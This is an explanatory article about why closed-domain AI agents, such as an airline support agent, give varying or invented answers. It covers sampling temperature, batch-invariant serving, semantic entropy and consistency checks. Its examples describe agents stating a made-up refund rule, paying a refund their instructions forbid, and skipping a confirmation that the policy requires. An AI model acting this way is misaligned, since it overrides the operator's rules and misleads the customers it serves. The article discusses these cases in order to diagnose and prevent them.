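# Non-determinism, confabulation and prompt deviation in closed-domain AI agents, and what guardrails can do

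## Closed-domain agents and how language models produce answers

A closed-domain agent is an AI agent that a business builds for a fixed set of tasks, such as answering an airline's customers. It reads and writes using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. The business gives the model instructions, company documents and software tools, so that the agent can look up or change a booking as well as discuss it.

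These agents fail in ways that ordinary software mostly doesn't. They can give two customers different answers to the same question, and they sometimes make up fluent answers or do what their instructions forbid. A language model can produce different output from the same input, which is called non-determinism, but it can also give the same wrong answer every time. Non-determinism therefore can't fully explain these failures, although people who build agents often blame it for all of them. Knowing what happens between a customer's message and the agent's reply helps to tell whether non-determinism caused a failure.

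### The parts of an agent

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls agents "domain-specific" if they have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. Its example is an airline support agent that can look up or refund a ticket but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. A general-purpose agent such as Claude Code, by contrast, can edit files, run commands and go online.

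The system prompt contains the business's standing instructions to the model and comes before anything a customer writes. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces one for an airline agent. The prompt assigns the model the role of a professional customer service agent, requires it to follow company policy, and lists fourteen tools for jobs such as booking, cancelling, checking a flight's status and transferring the customer to a human. Company rules are often too long to include in every prompt, so many agents also search a document store and copy the relevant passages into the prompt when a question arrives.

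Tools connect the model to the company's records. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, includes a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in a database that neither the agent nor the customer can see. The agent reads and changes records only by calling tools, six that write to the database and seven that don't. The tools are ordinary Python functions, so the same call on the same records always has the same result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise describes newer test environments as having tools, a database and a policy that the agent has to follow.

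The last part is the conversation history, which includes the customer's and the agent's messages and the results of tool calls. The software resends this history to the model at every step.

For example, a fictional airline requires customers to request refunds before travel. A customer gives the support agent a booking number, mentions having flown to Denver on Tuesday, and asks for a refund. The software finds the refund rule in the airline's documents, adds it to the system prompt and the conversation so far, and passes the combined text to the model. The model first outputs a tool call requesting the reservation details. The software runs the call, and the database returns a record showing that the customer has taken the flight. The software adds the record to the text and runs the model again, which now outputs a reply.

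In that reply, the agent could falsely tell the customer that refunds are available within 90 days after travel, or correctly say that they are available only before travel. It could also hand the customer over to a human employee, and whether that is right depends on when the system prompt calls for a handover. The customer cannot tell the false answer from the true one by its tone.

What happens next depends on whether the airline's rule is built into the refund tool or only written in the prompt. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into the tools: if the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other restrictions exist only as text. The free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Hong and colleagues point to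 a similar gap in τ²-bench, its successor, where an airline agent can cancel a flight that the customer has already flown because only the prompt forbids it. If the fictional airline's refund tool doesn't check dates, its agent can pay out the refund as well as promise it.

### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that fit better as the next one. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

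The conversion uses the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the airline agent's reply so far reads "Refund requests are possible", and only three tokens are in the running. "Only" leads towards "only before travel". "Within" leads towards "within 90 days after travel". "Through" leads towards "through a colleague". Give them invented scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the formula yields these probabilities:

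| Temperature | "only" | "within" | "through" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, about one reply in four would continue with "within". The software doesn't delete a token once it is drawn, and every later score depends on the text already there, so drawing "within" can lead the rest of the sentence to state a 90-day rule that doesn't exist.

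Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would give every customer the true answer here. Lowering the temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, but it doesn't change which token is most probable. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so the token with the higher score stays ahead at every temperature. If the scores of "only" and "within" were swapped, a lower temperature would make the agent worse, because sampling at temperature 1 would start about a quarter of customers on the path to the true answer, while greedy decoding would send them all down the path to the false one.

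The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at temperature 0, and providers treat that setting as a request for greedy decoding. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. This variation comes from the way providers' servers do the arithmetic.

On several recent models, a business can't set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets any temperature other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a similar error from the small model GPT-5 nano, which accepted only a temperature of 1. Google now tells developers moving to its latest Flash models to remove the setting from their requests. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6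 Flash* page explains that the system ignores a custom temperature, so a company could carry over a temperature of 0 from an older model and believe it was still in force.

Claude Opus 5 also generates reasoning by default before the visible reply, and Anthropic bills that reasoning as output tokens even when the customer's software never receives the text. Two runs of the same request can diverge in the reasoning as well as in the reply.

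### Three things people call non-determinism

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains a catalogue of AI risks with an entry called *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*. The entry defines the term as different outputs for the same input. It lists random sampling and differences in floating-point arithmetic as sources, which fit the definition. It also lists slight rephrasing of the prompt, which doesn't fit because a rephrased prompt is a different input. The entry calls all of these "unpredictability". This usage is common, and it groups three things that an airline would have to fix differently.

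Non-determinism, in the strict sense, is variation between replies to identical requests. The airline can measure it by sending exactly the same text fifty times, including the system prompt and documents, and comparing the replies. Some providers let developers fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, which should make a run repeatable. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes this as a "best effort" and does not guarantee identical output.

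Wording sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by a small, irrelevant change in the request. For example, an agent might give different refund rules to a customer who writes "Can I get a refund for Tuesday's flight?" and one who writes "Tuesday's flight, refund possible?" In an older prompting guide for its Gemini models, Google warned developers that small changes to a prompt can change the output a lot. This does not require randomness, because an agent that always gives the same reply to the same text could still give these two customers different rules every time.

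An agent's behaviour can also be hard to predict even if it would be the same on every run. For example, a customer might complain at length about the food and then ask, in a mix of two languages, for a refund for half a journey. The airline may not know how the agent will reply because it hasn't tried that conversation yet, and it won't find out by repeating requests it has already tested.

Real cases are often hard to classify. FINOS gives the example of a support assistant that answers one user's billing query definitively and gives another user a conflicting answer. The cause could be non-determinism, but two customers rarely use the same words or have the same account history, so it could just as well be sensitivity to wording or a difference between the accounts. There is no way to tell which without rerunning the identical request.

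The same ambiguity affects a standard measure of reliability. Yao and colleagues ran each τ-bench task repeatedly and reported pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. Another language model played the customer, and its wording changed from run to run, so the drop reflects both non-determinism and sensitivity to wording.

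If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each independent attempt, the agent would succeed eight times in a row about 2% of the time. The real figure is more than ten times that, so the agent must have handled some tasks correctly nearly every time, with its failures concentrated in the others.

### What counts as an error, and against which standard

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, where arbitrary means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes an incorrect one. The paper distinguishes confabulations from systematic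 errors, in which a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

In the airline example, repeating the request helps show whether a wrong answer is a confabulation or a systematic error. If ten identical requests produce "only before travel" seven times and "within 90 days" three times, those three are confabulations. If all ten produce "within 90 days", the agent is making a systematic error, perhaps because its training text included many rules from other airlines. Asking again can expose a confabulation, but it would only repeat a systematic error and leave someone who asked twice to be safe more confident in the false answer.

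Not everyone separates confabulation from other errors in this way. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford group behind the research, criticizes the use of the more popular word, "hallucination", for almost every kind of error. The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" nearly as broadly in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. It includes any false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that diverges from the prompt. Researchers still use the narrow sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated runs. This sense is also more useful for choosing a remedy, because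 comparing repeated answers may catch confabulations but can't catch an error that is the same every time.

Prompt deviation is behaviour that breaks the system prompt or leaves its scope. It need not involve a false statement. An airline agent deviates if it gives a customer sound tax advice, or if it correctly explains that the rules forbid a refund and then pays it anyway. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might process a return the customer wanted without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. Their scoring would count this as a success, because it mainly compares the final database with the correct one.

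A guardrail is a check or restriction around the model that can block, change or redirect what the agent writes or does. Some guardrails use another trained model, and others use fixed program code.

All of these terms presuppose a standard of correctness. The standard for a closed-domain agent is unusual because its answers must be supported by the material it was given. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) distinguishes closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model told to use only the supplied material adds information that isn't there, from open-domain hallucinations, in which it confidently makes false claims about the world without reference to any supplied text. A summary containing a detail that the original article lacks is a closed-domain error, even if the detail is true.

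So when the airline agent offers refunds within 90 days after travel, it makes a closed-domain error because the supplied policy contradicts the answer, even though another airline may have such a rule. Many errors are therefore easier to check than they would be for a general chatbot, because a human or automated reviewer can compare the reply with the supplied text. But the agent's grounding, the support its answers have in the sources it was given, is only as good as those sources. If the airline changed its refund rule last month and never updated the document, an agent that repeats the old rule gives the customer a wrong answer without making a closed-domain error.

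## Why the same request can get different answers

The most obvious source of variation is the deliberate random sampling of tokens. A business that wants the same reply every time can try fixing the seed, so that the random draws repeat, or requesting greedy decoding, which uses no random draws.

Both remedies depend on the model computing exactly the same scores for the same text each time. On most servers it doesn't, so temperature 0 reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

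### How identical requests get different scores

The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a simplified format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format rounds it to 1,250.

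The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose the toy format rounds to the nearest value it can hold. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real formats keep more digits than this one, though sometimes hardly any more, and the effect is the same. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

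A model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and rounding makes its scores depend slightly on the order of those additions. On a busy server, other customers' requests change that order from one run to the next.

A graphics chip (GPU) would waste most of its capacity if it handled one request at a time, so servers process many requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how current servers let new requests join the batch and finished ones leave it between tokens. An airline customer's request might share the chip with three other requests while the model computes one token and with forty a moment later.

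The batch size affects how the chip divides the work. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the chip has to add up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If that row is alone in the batch, the chip splits it between two processors to keep both busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the chip then adds the two results. If the batch contains four such rows, the chip can keep both processors busy with whole rows, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. Both methods give the same sum in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the last digits differ.

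Long conversations can also make answers vary. Servers often save the results of processing earlier messages to avoid repeating the work. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount of saved work a server reuses also changes how it groups the additions. This matters for agents because their software resends the whole conversation at every step.

Most of these rounding differences are too small to change the text. Under greedy decoding, they affect it only if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. In the refund example, "only" scored 3 and "within" scored 2, a gap too wide for any plausible rounding error to close. If they had scored 3.001 and 3.000, "only" might come out ahead in one batch and "within" in the next. The software would then add a different token, and the model would compute every later score from different text.

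### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It used temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Later splits were mostly among the 992 texts with "Queens".

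Thinking Machines Lab disputes engineers' usual explanation for this variation, which is that a GPU's parallel threads add their results in whatever order they happen to finish. Some GPU operations do work this way, but the lab argues that the computation that produces a model's scores typically uses none of them, because programmers have found equally fast methods with a fixed order. As a check, it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. The calculation used floating-point numbers and many parallel threads, so the results should have varied if the usual explanation were right.

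So a server that received the same requests, batched in the same way, would return the same replies. A customer can get different replies to the same request because the customer has no control over the rest of the batch. The missing property is batch invariance, the post's term for a request getting the same result whatever the size of its batch. When the company replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation.

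*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still mentions thread scheduling as a possible cause of the variation, although its own experiments produced it by batching test prompts with other prompts. The cause matters for testing because, if it is batching, an airline that tests its agent on an idle server at night could get the same reply fifty times and still see different replies on a busy Monday morning.

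### Which tokens flip, and how the chance grows with length

Fu and colleagues ran four small open-weight models on four kinds of GPU, repeated each set-up 50 times with batches of 2 to 16 prompts, and measured how much each token's probability varied before the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%. The sizeable changes occurred in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives a slightly wider range of 0.1 to 0.9).

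The models' raw scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, a small change $\Delta z$ in a token's score changes its probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

Rounding has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A score change of 0.02 moves a token's probability by half a percentage point if that probability is 0.5, but by only about 0.02 of a percentage point if it is 0.99.

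Probabilities move in the 0.2-to-0.8 range, but under greedy decoding the text changes only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. A token at 0.7 will stay ahead of a rival at 0.25 even if both shift by a percentage point. Fu and colleagues also argue that the effect is significant at temperatures above 0. That seems right if the business has fixed the seed, since a small shift can change which token the same draw selects. Without a fixed seed, the random draws cause far more variation than rounding could add.

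Once two replies to the same request diverge, they rarely converge again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then under load, and compared each pair of replies token by token. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched for all 512. In most pairs, the second mismatch came almost immediately after the first.

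Rare flips can therefore still affect a large share of long replies. As an illustration, suppose that each token has a 0.0005 chance of flipping relative to an earlier run, and that flips are independent. The chance that a reply of $n$ tokens diverges somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^n$$

That comes to about 5% for 100 tokens, 39% for 1,000 and 92% for 5,000. The rate is invented, and real flips aren't independent because they cluster at near ties, such as the 103rd token, where the thousand Feynman texts diverged. But longer outputs are still more likely to contain a flip, which is a problem for agents that reason at length before each short reply, since the reasoning tokens count too.

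### Different text and different answers

Variation between runs matters more to a customer when it changes the answer than when it changes only the wording. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first systematic studies of this variation. It tested five models hosted by outside providers, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

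GPT-4o's answers varied less than its wording. On a set of navigation puzzles with worked examples in the prompt, it chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions, but produced exactly the same text on only 46%. It was much less consistent on college mathematics, where it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the questions and never produced the same text ten times. It got 88% of the mathematics questions right in at least one run but only 44% right in every run, so for a large share of them, whether a customer who asked once got the right answer would have depended on the batch.

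Atil and colleagues couldn't see inside the providers' servers, so they could only guess at the cause. But Llama-3-8B became deterministic when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, which fits the batching explanation. They also found that longer outputs varied more.

The models in that study are now old. Xin and colleagues' measurements from November 2026 use somewhat newer ones, and they changed nothing except the server's load. They gave 1,319 school-level maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B using greedy decoding, first with 8 problems in progress at a time, then with 64, then with all of them at once. These were the results on a standard server:

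| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

The load changed the text of most of Qwen's responses but few of its answers, and accuracy barely moved because the answers that got worse and those that got better nearly cancelled out. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a similar result for data-processing tasks. At temperature 0, the text differed between runs 1% to 7% of the time, but a different model, used as a judge, rated the outputs equivalent in more than 99% of cases.

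The 2026 results look much more reassuring than the 2024 ones, at least partly because of the tasks. Both models in the 2026 test solve about 94% of the problems, so few of their answers are close calls. Atil and colleagues found that, with worked examples in the prompt, models changed their answers less on tasks where they were more accurate. An airline agent will probably answer consistently when its documents state a refund rule plainly, and less consistently when two rules might cover a half-used ticket. Customers are also most likely to dispute replies in unclear cases like this.

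### What deterministic serving offers in late 2026

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can now remove this variation by using batch-invariant routines, but they are slower. They add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so they can't use the fastest method for each size. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the default software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the default.

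Two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In one of its tests, 50 trials of the same prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs on a standard server, but only one in deterministic mode.

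More than a year later, neither program turns the feature on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta, lists the models the developers have tested, and warns that it may reduce speed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that also works at temperatures above 0. The mode uses the same seed for every request unless the developer supplies another, so a business can keep random sampling and still reproduce a reply exactly.

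These promises need testing. Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies in SGLang's deterministic mode stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed when another request used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a student project, tested the first version of vLLM's feature on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on the students' machines. The project didn't test the model for which the feature's developers had claimed success, and vLLM has since validated many more models.

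Other researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. With LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, the server generates tokens in the normal fast way, then checks them by recomputing a block of recent tokens in a fixed-size batch, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It sends the matching tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it uses the recomputed token, discards the tokens that followed and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *MarginGate* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checking further by verifying a token only when the leading candidates are so close that rounding could have changed the choice.

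LLM-42's main attraction is that a developer can switch determinism on for a single request. In Gond and colleagues' demonstration, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable reply, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens a second, while LLM-42 slowed it only to 911.

CoRun keeps the standard routines but controls the size of the batches they process. The server processes each new prompt alone, then fills every later batch up to a fixed size, 256 in the main experiments, using dummy entries when there are too few real requests. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more throughput than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. On a quiet server, however, the dummy entries waste computation. With a single active request and more than 64 slots to fill, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode. It therefore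 suits large overnight test runs better than a support line that receives only a few requests at a time.

Detent is the newest of these systems and, by its developers' figures, the fastest. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the server switching between routines as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that control the switching and tunes them to the expected traffic before the server starts. Its latency per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The highest of those figures come from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing. Detent's speed depends on how accurate the traffic forecast is. In the worst case, a server tuned for the wrong kind of traffic took about four times as long as one tuned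 for the right kind.

If these systems also run at near-standard speed outside the laboratory, slowness will no longer be a good reason to accept rounding differences. Even then, none of them is guaranteed to produce the same text after a change of hardware or software. Detent's guarantee also ends if the operator retunes it.

### What commercial APIs let a business control

Most of these options are unavailable to an airline that rents its model through a commercial API, the interface its software uses to send requests to a provider. The provider chooses the serving software and fills the batches. The airline can only adjust the settings on its requests, and the newest models accept fewer settings. Like recent Claude Opus models, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only its default temperature, and according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, developers can't turn off its reasoning. Random draws will cause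 most of the variation an airline sees with this model.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, so developers have to check that a model supports a setting before relying on it.

Setting a seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI told developers to keep every other setting the same and to check the "system fingerprint" in each response, a code that changes when OpenAI updates the model or the systems that run it. In October 2025 a developer started a forum thread called *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* after finding that OpenAI's newer Responses interface had no seed setting and that the older interface marked the setting as deprecated.

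Model versions also change, and no seed or temperature setting protects against that. According to its list of models, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, including the dated version from August 2025, which will have lasted about sixteen months. Replacements arrive much sooner. OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its API on November 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists breaking changes for developers who switch from earlier models.

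A version change can replace one consistent answer with another, whereas rounding and sampling can make answers vary from run to run. The airline might send its refund question fifty times in November and get the same answer each time, then repeat the test in January and get a different but equally consistent answer. The airline can't detect this by repeating the question on a single day, so it needs to save its test questions and rerun them after every model change.

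### Whether to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab thinks engineers should get rid of non-determinism. In a post, it criticizes the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in an already probabilistic system, calling this "defeatism". For a business, the best argument for removing non-determinism is that repeatable replies make faults traceable. If a customer complains that the agent promised a refund after travel, the airline can rerun the saved conversation to reproduce the promise, then change one document or instruction and see whether the promise goes away. An outside auditor with the same set-up could do this too. Atil and colleagues also note that software that reads a model's output can break when the format changes, even if a human would find the same answer in it.

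Gond and colleagues argue for requiring exact repeatability only where it is needed, such as in evaluations, safety audits and regression tests. They say most other traffic gains nothing from it, and creative work benefits from variety. The measurements on easy tasks support them, since most of the changes there were in wording. Much of the demand for determinism also comes from people who train models, because small mismatches between the training and serving software can ruin a training run, a problem that doesn't arise for a support agent.

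For a closed-domain agent, the selective position looks stronger. An airline needs two customers to read the same refund rule, but the wording can differ. If the rules differ, the cause is more likely to be random sampling, or a question the documents don't settle, than the server, so a deterministic server is an expensive way to prevent the problem. Repeatability is worth paying for in testing and in investigating complaints. In live service, the airline can accept varied wording as long as something checks the final reply or action before it takes effect.

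Identical outputs can still be wrong. In Xin and colleagues' maths test, SGLang's deterministic mode solved 93.6% of the problems with the Qwen model, no better than the standard server at any load. It got the same problems wrong each time. A support agent at temperature 0 can likewise repeat the same invented rule.

Determinism also does not prevent different wordings of a question from getting different answers, because batch invariance guarantees the same output only for the same input. When a customer rephrases a question, the model receives different tokens and computes different scores, which can differ from the original scores by far more than rounding error.

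## When varying answers are confabulations

Varying answers include confabulations only if some of them are wrong. The Feynman texts split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", but both are true, so neither was a confabulation. In the sotorasib example from OATML, the Oxford research group, only the answers that named the wrong protein variant were confabulations. But the model produced the correct answers by the same random sampling, so a doctor who got one was lucky, and a tester who asked once and got one would have learned little about the model.

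OATML excludes from confabulations the misconceptions a model learned from training data, the reasoning mistakes it makes every time, and the "lies" that training rewarded it for telling. The group thinks these errors need separate treatment, even though they can look the same to a reader.

### What randomness contributes

The airline example can test the claim that non-determinism causes confabulation. Suppose the document search fails to find the refund rule, so the model has to answer from its general training. Treat each possible reply as a single choice. The false "within 90 days after travel" has a score of 2.0, the true "only before travel" has 1.8, and handing the customer over to a colleague has 0. The temperature formula gives these probabilities:

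| Setting | False rule | True rule | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 59.2% | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the airline has removed all the variation, and the share of customers who hear the true rule has fallen from 42% to zero. An engineer who asks the question ten times will now get the same answer each time and classify the error as systematic, although the model's scores haven't changed.

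If the temperature stays at 1 but the search finds the rule and the true answer's score rises to 7, that answer's probability rises to 99.2%, and fewer than one customer in a hundred gets the false rule. The random draw works as before, but the other answers have almost no probability left.

So the model's uncertainty creates the competing answers, and randomness only selects among them. Randomness can still do harm. If the scores of 2.0 and 1.8 were swapped, sampling would sometimes produce a false answer and greedy decoding would not. But even with greedy decoding, the answer can depend on how the question is worded, because a gap of only 0.2 is small enough that a slight rephrasing could put the other answer ahead.

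Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured what a lower temperature does to real errors. The researchers, from IBM, put each question of a multiple-choice knowledge test to a model ten times and called the model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. These are their results for two of Meta's models from 2024:

| Model and temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Average accuracy |
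|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 80.5% |

Lowering the temperature made the small model consistent on many more questions, but about half of the newly consistent answers were wrong. Its accuracy rose by only three points. The larger model barely varied at any temperature and still got about one question in six wrong every time.

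Ten matching answers are better evidence of correctness when they are sampled at a higher temperature, because the answers are then more likely to differ. In the same figures, 86% of the small model's consistent answers were right at temperature 1.0, compared with 73% at 0.3.

### How semantic entropy measures disagreement

To use disagreement between answers as a warning, a program has to ignore differences in wording. "You must ask before you fly" and "Refunds are only possible before departure" mean the same thing. OATML's method, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning.

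The program first asks the model the same question several times, ten in OATML's main experiments. It then sorts the answers into groups by mutual entailment: two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement. Finally, the program calculates the share $p_i$ of answers in each group and computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose five of the airline agent's ten answers give the 90-day rule, four say "only before travel" and one hands the customer over. With shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, $H$ is about 0.94. It can range from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, when all ten mean different things. Semantic entropy can't detect a systematic error, because ten answers that are all wrong in the same way also give 0.

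This version counts answers, so it works with a commercial model that returns only text. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and OATML found that the two performed about equally well.

The repeated answers must come from random sampling. Under greedy decoding they would nearly all match, and $H$ would be close to 0 even when the model's scores are almost tied. OATML sampled its ten answers at temperature 1 and separately generated one at temperature 0.1, which it graded as the model's actual answer. An airline could likewise send customers the low-temperature answer and use the others only to estimate how far to trust it.

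Grouping can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The program put these answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although the difference hardly matters. The order of the answers can also affect the result, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* proposes letting an answer belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order.

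Long replies contain many claims, so they have to be split up before they can be checked. OATML had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the program measured how much those answers and the original claim differed from one another. Checking an agent's reply to a complicated refund request this way might take dozens of extra model calls.

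### How well disagreement predicts errors

OATML scored semantic entropy by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts differences in wording as well as meaning, scored 0.691. The models dated from 2023, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

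A later paper, *BEACON* (2026), reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. Its combined detector, which uses semantic entropy as one of 31 signals, reached 0.825 in its best run. *BEACON* is presenting a rival method, so the comparison may favor that method. Still, the drop from 0.790 to 0.595 suggests that performance depends heavily on the questions, so an airline can't assume that either figure applies to refund requests.

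A simpler check has produced clearer results on more recent models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked four leading models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, a test of short answers from memory. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program used the first answer. Otherwise it declined to answer. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, and could be off by a point:

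| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, and for Claude Opus 4.5 about one third. A single repetition therefore exposed many errors of early 2026 models, because the answers changed. The rest got through because the model gave the same wrong answer twice. The check also rejected some right answers, which lowered the share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. In a support agent, each of these rejections would cause an unnecessary handover.

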